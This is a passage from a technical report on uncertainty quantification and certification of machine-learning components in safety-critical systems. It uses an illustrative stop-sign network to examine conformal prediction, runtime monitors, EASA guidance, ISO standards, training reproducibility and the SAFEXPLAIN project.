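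Calibration also can't establish small failure probabilities from little data. To confirm that a score of 0.9999 means one error in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 independent pictures with that score, all classified correctly.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, which for the stop-sign network could contain "stop", "no stop" or both. The team takes 999 labelled pictures not used in training and gives each one a strangeness score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. The team then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 990th as the cut-off. For a new picture, the set includes every answer whose strangeness is no higher than the cut-off.

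The guarantee assumes only that the 1,000 pictures were equally likely to arrive in any order, a property called exchangeability. The new picture's right answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,000th in strangeness. In 99% of cases it ranks between 1st and 990th, and the set contains it. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but a bad network will often produce sets with both answers, which leave the car without a decision.

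With n calibration images, conformal prediction can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 images. That is about a third of the number required by the rule of three, because the conformal guarantee holds only on average across possible calibration sets.

The guarantee also averages over all classes. If only one picture in 200 shows a stop sign, the prediction sets could leave out "stop" every time and still meet the 99% target. Calibrating separately on pictures of stop signs would fix this. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated the problem by resampling a test set to make some classes more common. The guarantee failed even though the images came from the same source.

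*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested shifts between environments by mixing 26 domains, with three classes in each, in varying proportions. It averaged every result over 15 random splits. In some mixtures, the standard method included the right answer less often than required. Three adaptive versions met the requirement in every mixture. So did a method that prepares for the worst domain, but it included the right answer far more often than required, which generally means larger prediction sets. These results cover new mixtures of familiar domains, so they don't show how the methods would perform in an unfamiliar one, such as a car's first drive in snow.

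*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined models before and after the COVID-19 pandemic began. The strangeness scores had risen sharply on the tasks where conformal prediction failed catastrophically. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of these scores was 0.68 to 0.96, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A cut-off set using the old data is almost useless after a change that large.

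Restoring coverage after a distribution shift requires some knowledge of the shift. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, recalibrate on new images that the network has labelled itself. This recovered part of the lost coverage on three image collections but made the prediction sets larger, and their guarantee weakens as the shift grows. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tested several versions of conformal prediction in monitors that predict collisions with walls and other vehicles. The "robust" version assumes that the shifted data stay within a stated statistical distance of the calibration data. For a car, someone would have to choose that distance before knowing what conditions the car will meet on the road.

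### Detecting unfamiliar pictures

A detector of unfamiliar inputs checks whether a picture resembles the network's training data. Comparing pictures directly is difficult because a 512 by 512 pixel colour picture contains 786,432 values. Cima and colleagues suggest reducing each picture to a few features, such as brightness and contrast, or to a short code from which a second network can rebuild it. If the features differ markedly from those of the training data, the picture is unfamiliar, but a picture of a sign with a foreign design may still pass the check.

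The team can therefore measure how often the detector raises a false alarm on familiar roads, but no test covers everything unfamiliar. Keeping false alarms rare requires a very low rate per picture. At 30 pictures a second, a 1% rate means an alarm about every three seconds, and one alarm in ten hours requires a rate of about one in a million.

Estimating what share of the network's mistakes a detector catches is even harder. To claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90%, the team needs 29 independent misses by the network, all caught by the detector. If the network misses one sign in 10,000, collecting 29 misses takes about 290,000 encounters with signs.

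Cima and colleagues also doubt that a monitor can replace evidence about the network. Recognising danger may be as hard as the original task, and the fallback, such as stopping on a motorway, may be unsafe. Even a perfect monitor would only report the network's failures, however frequent they were.

### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a separate program around an unchanged network. It groups situations by conditions the car can observe, such as rain, darkness and speed, and uses test results to give each group an upper bound on the error rate. While the car is driving, the wrapper reports the bound for the current group. A further check determines whether the car is still inside its operating domain.

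The guarantee comes from applying the rule of three to each group, and it needs test encounters that represent each group. Finer groups describe the current situation better but contain less data. If the team divides its 30,000 clean encounters into ten equal groups, each group supports a bound of only one miss in 1,000. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must be loosened to about one in 570. The wrapper adjusts its bound when conditions shift from one group to another, but it keeps reporting the old bound after a change that the groups don't account for, such as a new sign design.

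Related methods also account for uncertainty about which situation the car is in. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) identifies critical conditions through hazard analysis and links them with data and model uncertainty in one probability model. In a case study of object detection for automated parking, the probability model calculates the expected performance and its variance from current observations. The result depends on the probabilities engineers put into the model.

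*CUBICS* (2026) divides the operating domain into situations, sets a safety contract for each component in each situation, and updates its estimates with evidence from operation. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability that records how much evidence supports an estimate. The calculation usually starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome. For the stop-sign network, 30,000 encounters without a miss would then give an expected miss rate of 1 in 30,002, about a third of the 95% upper bound from the same data. Two suppliers with identical test records could report figures that differ by a factor of about three if one gives the expected value and the other gives the bound.

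## What do current rules and standards require?

Current rules name some sources of uncertainty and require developers to control several of them, but most don't specify how to measure them, so two suppliers can follow the same rule and report different figures. Hardware faults are almost the only source with a numerical limit. Civil aviation has the most detailed public guidance.

### EASA's guidance of 2024

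EASA published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper in March 2024 for applicants who want to use machine learning before formal rules exist. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is not binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through a document called a Certification Review Item. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) reports that EASA has already done so with several early applicants.

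The paper distinguishes "objectives", which applicants should meet, from "anticipated means of compliance", which describe how EASA currently expects applicants to meet them. Much of its material on chance is in the means of compliance and so has less weight.

### Two labels for every source

Objective SA-01 requires a safety assessment that covers whatever machine learning adds to the system. Under the means of compliance SA-01-4, the applicant lists the sources of uncertainty and classifies each as epistemic or aleatory (also called aleatoric). SA-01-5 requires the applicant to keep aleatory uncertainty as small as practical and to assess its effects on the whole system. Any probability calculation must allow for this uncertainty "in a way that does not compromise safety". Epistemic uncertainty falls under separate objectives for data and training.

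EASA calls uncertainty epistemic if the training data do not adequately cover the operating domain, or if the domain itself needs to be better defined. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the data, for example from sensor noise or wrong labels. EASA takes the two terms from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who held that the modeller chooses where to draw the boundary between them. The table applies EASA's definitions to the stop-sign network.

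| Source | Class under EASA's definitions |
|---|---|
| Too few pictures of snow in the training data | Epistemic |
| Camera noise | Aleatory |
| Wrong labels | Aleatory, although a second labeller could correct many of them |
| Random starting weights | Neither |
| Rounding on the car's chip | Neither |
| Answers that arrive too late | Neither |

Random starting weights fit neither of the two classes, because they are not randomness in the data and collecting more data does not reliably remove their effect. An applicant would still have to choose one, and two applicants might choose differently. The choice matters because the class determines which objectives apply. SA-01-4 also has no minimum list of sources, so a team that overlooked rounding could submit a list without it.

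EASA points out that uncertainty is not new in safety assessment. Existing guidance already requires engineers to allow for imprecision in component failure rates. The comparison has limits, because a network's error rate can change almost tenfold with the mix of road conditions, so a safety margin that suits a chip may be much too small for a network. EASA acknowledges in a footnote to the Concept Paper that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging".

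SA-01-9 is easier to check. If a design relies on two independent items, the applicant should take care that the second improves reliability, for example by checking that the two items' errors are uncorrelated. Two stop-sign networks that differ only in their seeds would probably fail this check, because they share about half their errors. EASA does not specify how much correlation is acceptable.

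### From test results to a failure probability

EASA also suggests a procedure for turning test results into the probability required for a safety assessment. The applicant defines the ways the network can fail, chooses a measure for each, and adds a margin for unseen data. The applicant then accounts for the conventional software that processes the network's output, and finally looks for conditions with unusually high error rates.

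Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network fails when it doesn't report a stop sign before the car reaches the line. In 60,000 independent approaches, it misses three signs, or one in 20,000. The 95% upper bound for three misses is about 7.75/60,000, or one in 7,700. If the car meets two signs an hour, that bound is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour. A map check that catches half of them would reduce this to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 13 times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a "major" failure. If all three misses happened in snow, the team might exclude snow from the operating domain, but it would need a new test to support a lower figure.

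The applicant chooses the margin. LM-04, one of the objectives for learning, requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", but EASA acknowledges that bounds based on a network's complexity are often too loose for large networks. It therefore also allows bounds based on a large separate test set, like the one in this example. EASA warns that errors measured this way are averages, so they may hide a dangerous condition.

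### Reproducible training

EASA's Objective LM-07-SL requires applicants to provide "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process". EASA does not specify whether this means bitwise or statistical reproducibility, but its guidance on the means of compliance suggests statistical. There, EASA advises choosing a type of model complex enough to fit the data but not so complex that its results vary widely, "in order to ensure reproducibility".

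To estimate that variation, EASA suggests methods such as k-fold sampling, in which the team trains several times and leaves out a different part of the data each time. The resulting networks will differ partly because their data differ and partly because almost any small change early in training produces nearly the full training variation. To find how much of the difference is due to chance in training, a team has to retrain on unchanged data, which EASA does not mention here.

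The next objective, LM-08, requires the bias and variance of the selected model to meet levels set in advance. EASA measures bias as the mean of the "in-sample error", which is the network's error on its training data, and variance as the statistical variance of that error. A single network has only one in-sample error, so the variance is undefined until someone specifies what is allowed to vary.

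Suppose the stop-sign team trains five networks, with training errors of 0.8%, 0.9%, 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2% (again invented). One laboratory calculates the spread between the networks and gets a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points. Another takes only the middle network, scores each picture as 0 or 1, and calculates the spread between pictures:

√(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0995

That is about 10 percentage points, or 70 times as much. Both laboratories could argue that they followed the text. The second figure would be the same for every network with a 1% error, so it contains no information about randomness in training.

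LM-11 requires an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability. EASA names replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors as possible causes of instability, and says that random initialisation and some other sources "may also be considered", so analysing random initialisation is optional. This may matter less than it seems, because a team that replaces a few data points and retrains will see nearly the full training variation anyway. A bigger problem is that EASA does not state how many times to retrain or how much the results may differ. Under LM-02, applicants set the acceptable level of stability themselves, so a team whose networks vary a lot could set a lenient one.

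### What the team has to record

LM-02 also requires the applicant to identify the hardware and software used for training and the strategy for choosing the starting weights. The applicant could describe that strategy as drawing the weights from a normal distribution, without giving the seed. Objective CM-01, on configuration management, includes reproducibility among its principles. Its means of compliance list the datasets and the tools that transform the data, but not the seed, the random number generator or the settings for parallel arithmetic, which are all needed to repeat the training exactly. An assessor could still ask for these, because EASA describes its list of principles as incomplete.

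EASA attaches less weight to the training computer than these objectives suggest. Under LM-03, the applicant must qualify the training environment only as far as the safety argument relies on it. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on it as little as possible and concentrate on the frozen network. This is close to the view that a frozen network's history doesn't matter, which makes the purpose of the reproducibility objective less clear. The objective is most useful for a network that the manufacturer will later retrain, or for conditions that no test has covered.

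EASA gives no general exemption to applicants who start from somebody else's network. If the applicant trains a pre-trained network further, all the learning objectives apply. If the applicant buys a finished network, it can use the supplier's documents as evidence of reproducible training and stable learning. If the documents are not good enough, the applicant has to meet those objectives directly, which may be impossible without the supplier's data.

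### Moving the network to another computer

Under EASA's IMP-01, the applicant states in advance how far the converted network's outputs may differ from the original's. The applicant also sets other requirements at this stage, including a worst-case execution time. EASA's guidance on arithmetic variation therefore accepts a tolerance instead of exact equality, but leaves its size to the applicant.

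The tolerance also affects how much work the applicant has to do. EASA allows changes of arithmetic during implementation, such as a switch to fixed-point numbers, if they do not affect the network's behaviour beyond the tolerance. A change that exceeds the tolerance has to go back to the learning stage for verification. If the stop-sign team's conversion shifts scores by up to 0.002, it would be allowed under a tolerance of 0.01 but would have to go back under a tolerance of 0.001.

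IMP-07 requires the applicant to identify differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the converted network, and to assess their possible effects. EASA gives mathematical libraries and machine-learning frameworks as examples. The objective does not apply if the applicant does all the verification on the target platform. This exemption makes sense because tests on the target chip already include its rounding. But the tests need to use the same software version and batch size as the finished product, since either can change the arithmetic on the same chip.

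EASA acknowledges under IMP-05 that existing aviation guidance covers programmable logic chips and custom-made chips but does not account for the peculiarities of GPUs, such as "very complex interference mechanisms or non-deterministic pipelining". It concludes that GPUs will need their own guidance. The gap concerns chips that run the network in service, so a developer can still train on GPUs. If an aircraft system needs a GPU on board, however, there is no agreed standard of evidence for the timing or repeatability of its results.

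### Conditions outside the operating domain

EASA expects a combination of measures for inputs outside the operating domain, including monitors that detect them and functions that keep the system safe when they occur. It notes that monitoring is fairly simple for a few sensor readings and much harder for camera images.

Before approval, applicants have to evaluate performance for every pair of parameters that define the domain. If these parameters include weather, lighting and sign condition, the stop-sign team would have to test snow at night, snow with faded signs, and faded signs at night, but not all three conditions together. A network can fail on a combination of three conditions even if it performs well on every pair.

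After approval, objective SA-03 requires measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that the design assumptions still hold, and the applicant again chooses the numbers.

### The highest assurance levels are excluded

Aviation's development assurance levels reflect how severe a function's failure could be: catastrophic (A), hazardous (B), major (C), minor (D) or without effect on safety (E). EASA will initially reject applications with machine learning at level A or B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. Applicants also may not give the network a lower level than the rest of the machine-learning component, even if they argue that the surrounding software will catch its mistakes.

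EASA attributes the exclusion to limited experience and a lack of means of compliance for some difficult objectives. The exclusion also avoids the hardest part of showing statistically that failure rates are low enough. By the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free fleet hours could support the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure, but a fleet could hardly accumulate enough hours to support the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for a catastrophic one.

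If EASA's scheme applied to cars, missing a stop sign would count as a hazardous failure when it could kill one or two people. That would put the function at level B, where EASA would not accept the network, at least not as the only safeguard.

### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes them as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. The act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life, but gives no figures for these requirements.

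Like the 2024 paper, the proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. It would change the legal weight of the guidance by turning it into specifications. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the affected regulations, including those on aircrew, air traffic management and aerodromes.

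EASA published Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, and comments closed on 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise from a distance or be absent (EASA, 2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, and the driving experiments described earlier suggest that its results vary more between runs than those of training on labelled pictures. Adding it therefore makes the lack of a number for reproducibility more serious.

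A blog post about the opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a potentially more important change. EASA could lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. Issue 2 based the level only on the harm a failure could do and allowed no reduction within a machine-learning component. Lowering the level has some merit, since a warning system that misses one hazard in 100 may still save lives. But the developer would have to demonstrate the benefit with data, and the uncertainties that make a failure rate hard to establish also affect the estimate of lives saved. The post also mentions "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real service to collect data. These could supply some of the failure-free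 hours that a statistical argument needs.

EASA's public summaries of the two proposals do not mention random initialisation or the reproducibility of training. For projects already under way, the 2024 paper remains the guidance until final rules replace it.

### ED-324, the joint industry standard

Aviation regulators usually rely on industry standards for technical detail. For example, the FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C for software. The planned equivalent for machine learning is ED-324, which the American body SAE will publish as ARP6983. A joint committee of SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE began work in 2019.

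EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A document of supporting information is due on 30 June 2027. In August 2025, the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave an earlier target of June 2026 for the standard. SAE's first ballot had already produced about 1,800 comments.

The slides describe draft 7, which covers supervised learning and networks that do not change in use. For aircraft, both the draft and EASA's guidance go up to level C. They differ for air traffic systems, which have separate scales where 1 is the strictest level. The draft would allow level 2 on the software assurance scale (SWAL) and level 3 on another scale (AL), but EASA's 2024 paper excludes both. A supplier of air traffic software could therefore follow the standard and still find that EASA will not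 accept the application.

The public material has no requirement about seeds, repeated training runs or exact repetition of results. When considering chance, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". They treat the supporting hardware, including graphics processors and sensors, as "random hardware".

This keeps the traditional division between systematic failures and random faults, but a network's occasional misses fit neither category. The slides partly acknowledge this by describing safety in machine learning as a matter of performance at agreed thresholds. Arithmetic variation also fits neither category. The committee's web page describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for a frozen network, whose output repeats exactly if the arithmetic is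 fixed and the design uses no random numbers.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the draft standard requires developers to put the software and hardware together before verifying that the converted network on the aircraft's computer matches the trained one. Examining each piece separately is not enough, because the compiler, the libraries and the chip jointly determine the rounding.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

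The FAA works from individual projects towards general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins product that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a function at level D, for which the pilot makes every decision. The company submitted a description of the network, its training data, the training procedure and the test results. The FAA then recorded an agreed means of compliance in an issue paper.

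In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics on which an applicant should set requirements:

- precision, or how closely the output matches the expected output in the data
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operating domain
- expected error in use
- level of confidence, as a statistical assessment of the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

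All six concern the finished model or its data rather than differences between training runs. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that ED-324 emphasises the development process too much and evaluation of the deployed product too little. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy the FAA with extensive tests of one frozen network and still lack the evidence of reproducible training that EASA expects. The FAA's approach is more direct for one fixed product but helps less when the manufacturer retrains the network, because evidence from the old version is a poor guide to which errors the new one will make.

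American developers of automated vehicles can also use UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety cases of driverless products. It describes what a safety case should cover but does not set a required failure rate for a neural network.

In the United Kingdom, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a free method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, in 2021. It covers safety requirements, data, training and deployment, and includes a log in which developers explain their main training decisions. The log could include how many networks the team trained and why it chose one of them, which would reveal whether the team had selected a network with a lucky random seed. AMLAS is guidance, though, and sets no limit on how much networks may vary.

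The safety principles under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard applies to the whole vehicle and does not address the sources of uncertainty inside it. A stop-sign system that only supports a human driver would not count as self-driving under the act.

### A German specification and the international project

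Outside aviation, the document closest to the subject is DIN SPEC 92005 (2024), from the German standards body DIN. It deals specifically with quantifying uncertainty in machine learning and has requirements on sources of uncertainty, confidence and calibration. A temporary working group writes a DIN SPEC without needing the broad agreement required for a full DIN standard, so it can be published quickly. Manufacturers have no general duty to follow it.

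A requirement for calibration needs to specify precisely how calibration is measured. Suppose a network that recognises stop signs gives 100 pictures a score of 0.6 and another 100 a score of 0.8, and is right on 70 pictures in each set. If the developer puts all 200 pictures into one group, the average score is 0.7 and the accuracy is 70%, so the calibration error is zero. If the developer groups the pictures by score, the score differs from the accuracy by 0.1 in each group, so the calibration error is 0.1. Unless the requirement also fixed how to group the pictures, the developer could use one group and report a perfect result.

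The ISO/IEC project TS 25223 would provide international guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes many AI standards jointly with ISO. The project was still at an early stage in mid-2026. It is intended to become a technical specification, which ISO and IEC publish when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard.

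General standards for AI often mention randomness without setting requirements for it. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, lists the "stochastic solution approach" among the challenges in a report on testing machine-learning systems, but this does not establish how many networks testers should train or test.

### Functional safety and robustness

ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, connects AI with functional safety, the discipline behind ISO 26262. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II cannot fully meet them, but developers can identify other methods that provide the necessary confidence. For class III, no such methods are known. The stop-sign network would probably belong to class II if the team can show that its extra tests and monitors are good enough.

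The report also distinguishes uses of AI by their influence on safety. A network that decides when to brake has more influence than one that helps engineers write tests. These categories help a team decide how much evidence it needs, but TR 5469 contains no requirements because it is a technical report. The TS 22440 series is meant to supply them, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

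The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of methods, and part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. A further part is planned on statistical methods. Part 2 includes the property of stability, which means that a network's output stays the same while its input varies within a given region. This is close to what certified robustness measures.

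EASA uses the word "stability" both for this property, that a trained network's answer stays the same when its input changes slightly, and for the stability of the learning algorithm, that networks trained with the same recipe give similar answers. The first can hold without the second. A frozen stop-sign network may give the same answer for every small change to a picture, while a second network from the same recipe gives a different answer to the original picture. If a supplier reports only "stability", the assessor cannot tell which property the supplier tested.

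The series also sets no universal size for the changes that a network must withstand. The MNIST experiments showed that a slightly larger permitted change can sharply lower certified robustness, so two developers who choose different sizes could report very different percentages using the same rigorous method.

### The standards for cars

ISO 26262 sets the clearest numerical limit for any source discussed here: 10 FIT for random hardware faults at ASIL D. Its 2018 edition assumes conventional software and has no rules for training a neural network. Its general requirement for an upper estimate of the software's execution time still applies, but developers choose the estimation method, so two teams could obtain quite different figures for the same network.

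It also has rules for software tools. A developer considers whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product, and how likely other checks are to catch it. If the error could get through, the developer has to provide evidence that the tool is reliable. The library that trains the stop-sign network is such a tool, because a bug in it could corrupt the weights, and nobody could find the error by reading them. Because the rule concerns only faulty tools, it does not cover training variation, which occurs even when the library works perfectly and only the seed changes.

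ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing is broken, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). An example is the network's failure to recognise a sign half hidden by a branch, where the branch is a "triggering condition". The developer looks for such conditions, reduces the risk from the known ones and gathers evidence that the unknown ones are rare enough. This fills much of the gap left by ISO 26262. However, ISO 21448 does not give one acceptable miss rate for all products, so the developer has to set and justify the criteria.

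ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", roughly outputs that are not good enough for the task. It has no separate category for training variation. If an unlucky seed produced a network that performs badly in snow, the problem would presumably be classed as an output insufficiency. That is reasonable for the frozen network, but the classification would not show that four other seeds had produced better networks.

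### Where each source has a rule

The table shows which documents supply a term, a measurement, a control or a numerical limit for each source of uncertainty. ISO sells the documents marked †, and their entries are based only on public information. ISO/PAS 8800 is also available only for purchase, and its public scope does not make clear which measurements or limits it contains. The table omits ED-324, TS 25223 and TS 22440 because they have no final published text.

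| Source | Term | Measurement | Control | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and errors in the data | EASA, DIN SPEC 92005 | Applicant chooses | EASA: keep as small as practical | None |
| Training variation | EASA: "reproducibility" and "stability", without a precise definition | EASA: bias and variance, open to several readings | EASA: provide evidence of reproducible training | Applicant chooses |
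| Arithmetic variation | None | Applicant compares outputs | EASA: assess differences between platforms | Applicant chooses the tolerance |
| Random hardware faults | ISO 26262† | ISO 26262†, with several handbooks for failure rates | ISO 26262† | 10 FIT at ASIL D |
| Execution time | Worst-case execution time | Developer chooses the method | EASA and ISO 26262†: state an upper value | Depends on the product's deadline |
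| Random numbers drawn in use | None for neural networks | NIST tests, written for cryptography | None for neural networks | None |
| Inputs outside the operating domain | EASA, ISO 21448† | Applicant chooses | EASA: monitor inputs and keep the system safe | Applicant chooses |
| The frozen network's own errors | ISO 21448† | EASA: applicant's performance measures; DIN SPEC 92005: calibration | EASA and ISO 21448†: test and reduce | Developer derives it from the safety assessment |

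## How would a standard set limits and test them?

Applicants now choose their own limits for some sources of uncertainty. A standard that set those limits would first have to define what a developer must be able to reproduce. Some engineers want bitwise reproducibility. Others would accept statistical reproducibility, with results inside a stated spread. Still others would regulate the development process and monitor the product in use.

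### The case for repeating every bit

An assessor who can repeat the training exactly can confirm that the stop-sign network came from the declared data, which nobody could tell from its weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) makes this argument for open-source AI by analogy with "reproducible builds", where anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result is identical to the distributed program.

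Repeating training exactly also helps to find programming errors. Hyperscience, a company that sells document-processing software, warns that dangerous bugs can go unnoticed within the expected variation between training runs. Suppose retrained stop-sign networks miss between 3% and 15% of signs in snow, and a faulty library update raises one network's miss rate from 8% to 10%. The new rate is within the usual range, so it looks normal. But if training repeated exactly before the update, the first run afterwards will produce different weights, and the team will look for the reason. Exact repetition would not reveal a bug that was there from the start, because its effects would be the same in every run.

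Hatta reports that the US Software Engineering Institute thinks people overstate how irreproducible machine learning is. The institute argues that careful control of seeds and parallel processing leaves only well-understood engineering problems. Hatta also cites a team that recorded the random choices in training, patched the operations whose results varied between runs, and exactly reproduced six open-source models and a commercial one.

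Opponents object that making results repeatable slows computation. Thinking Machines Lab got a language model to give bit-identical answers in 1,000 runs, but lost about 61.5% of throughput. Another team later reduced the overhead to about 34%. These figures are a poor guide to a car, because most of the overhead comes from handling batches of varying size, and a car can process one picture at a time. For training, the slowdown is probably closer to the 15% that Summers and Dinneen measured.

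Differences between machines are a stronger objection. Hatta reports that PyTorch's guidance gives no general guarantee of exact repetition on other processors or versions, so an assessor who wants to repeat the run exactly in eight years will need the old GPUs. Where exact repetition is infeasible, Hatta proposes that developers declare a "reproducibility budget" of a numerical tolerance and a statistical test.

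Even where it works, exact repetition reproduces a lucky seed along with everything else.

### The case for a stated spread

Bit-for-bit repetition is useful in certification because a changed bit may be the only sign of a changed library. Boyer, in *On the Reproducibility of ML experiments*, calls it "not simply useless, it is meaningless", because nobody cares about the last bit of a very long calculation. That goes too far for certification, but Boyer is right that a result tied to one seed and one machine is weak evidence for the training recipe.

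A spread can still be used after the hardware changes. If the GPU goes out of production, the team can retrain on another type and check that the results fall in the same range. The spread also shows which conditions the network didn't learn from its data, as in the earlier example of snow. But the team has to pay for many training runs, and somebody has to decide how wide a spread is acceptable, although only one of the networks will be in the cars.

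### The case for regulating the process and watching the cars

No test before approval covers every road. Aviation software has long relied on a prescribed process instead, and a standard could combine such a process with data from use. *CUBICS* describes one source of these data, "shadow mode", in which the network runs in real cars without controlling them. The stop-sign team could search for junctions where the map shows a stop sign and the driver stopped, but the network reported nothing. This would reveal misses that would otherwise go unreported, except where the driver missed the sign too.

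*CUBICS* also allows for uncertainty about the conditions in which a miss happened. If a car assigns a probability of 70% to snow and 30% to rain, a miss counts as 0.7 of a failure in snow and 0.3 of a failure in rain. But ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 possible situations. If 30,000 encounters without a miss are spread evenly over them, each situation has about 29, which is only enough to bound its miss rate at 10%.

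Monitoring can measure a system's failure rate, which process rules leave unknown. But unless the system runs in shadow mode first, the public is already exposed to its failures while the data are being collected.

### How SAFEXPLAIN combined the three

SAFEXPLAIN was a European Union project that ran from 2022 to 2025 with six partners, led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC). It published the three-term formula by Brando and colleagues. The project's summary, *SAFEXPLAIN*, begins with the conflict between deep learning, which it calls stochastic, and safety practice, which is built on deterministic software and pass/fail tests. The partners planned to configure the computer to behave deterministically again and to apply probabilistic timing analysis to any remaining variation.

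*Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (Caro, Brando and Abella, 2024) compares the network's answers from redundant runs by meaning instead of requiring identical bits. Two runs agree if, for example, both report a stop sign with enough confidence. The method also alters the input slightly, such as by adding a little noise, so that each run does different arithmetic. A hardware fault is then less likely to produce the same wrong answer twice, and a vote among the runs can correct some of the network's own mistakes.

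Caro, Brando and Abella justify this by calling such functions intrinsically stochastic. That description is imprecise for a frozen network, but the method works without it. The method should help with isolated errors that depend on incidental pixel details, but it won't help with a sign behind a branch, because the sign is just as hidden in the noisy copy. BSC has released an open-source tool, described in its *Safexplain DIVRED*, so that others can try different alterations.

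*Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (Aldomà, Brando and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines several networks and can reject a picture instead of answering. A standard would have to specify how rejections count. If a stop-sign system rejected one approach in 100 and missed one sign in 10,000 of the rest, a test that ignored rejections would pass it, although drivers would get no help at 1% of signs.

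The project also wrote process rules. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex that adds AI steps to conventional safety management. *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025), by exida, a safety-certification company in the project, defines the scenarios for testing a function. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, the project's report to the EU on its work up to March 2024, describes different designs for networks that only add safety information, networks that intervene in safety management, and networks that perform the safety function themselves. It also describes checks for inputs unlike the training data, for familiar inputs on which the network is still unreliable, and for inputs with too little information, such as overlapping objects. These three checks correspond roughly to domain, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

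A demonstration released in July 2025 used a spacecraft docking case led by the space company AIKO. According to insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), the network influenced decisions but did not make them alone, while the platform monitored for drift and sensor faults. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* (October 2025) reports a live demonstration with sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate changes to the model, in which the diagnostics detected every injected anomaly.

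This is encouraging, but AIKO gives neither the number of anomalies nor the number of false alarms. If there had been 20 independent anomalies, detecting all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least about 86%. CORDIS also reports that "relevant entities in the domain" assessed the project's safety lifecycle positively, but this was an opinion on the process and did not certify any product.

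### Sorting the sources

SAFEXPLAIN treated the computer's arithmetic and the network's answers differently, and a standard could generalise that choice. For each source of uncertainty, the standard's writers would first ask whether design can remove it at a reasonable cost. If not, they would ask whether a test can show, with stated confidence, that it stays below a limit. A source that can be neither removed nor limited in this way can only be reported. Any source whose size can change after approval must also be monitored in use. The table applies this to the stop-sign network.

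| Source | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic variation on one type of chip | Remove | A fixed order of sums, software version and batch size make outputs repeat |
| Differences between laboratory and car chip | Bound | Conversion changes the numbers, but the team can compare them |
| Luck in choosing the best network | Remove | New test pictures give an unbiased result |
| Training variation | Bound for named tests, otherwise report | Fixing the seed repeats one draw and says nothing about others |
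| Wrong labels | Bound | An independent survey of the route gives an error rate |
| Camera noise | Bound and watch | Tests can include it, but cameras age |
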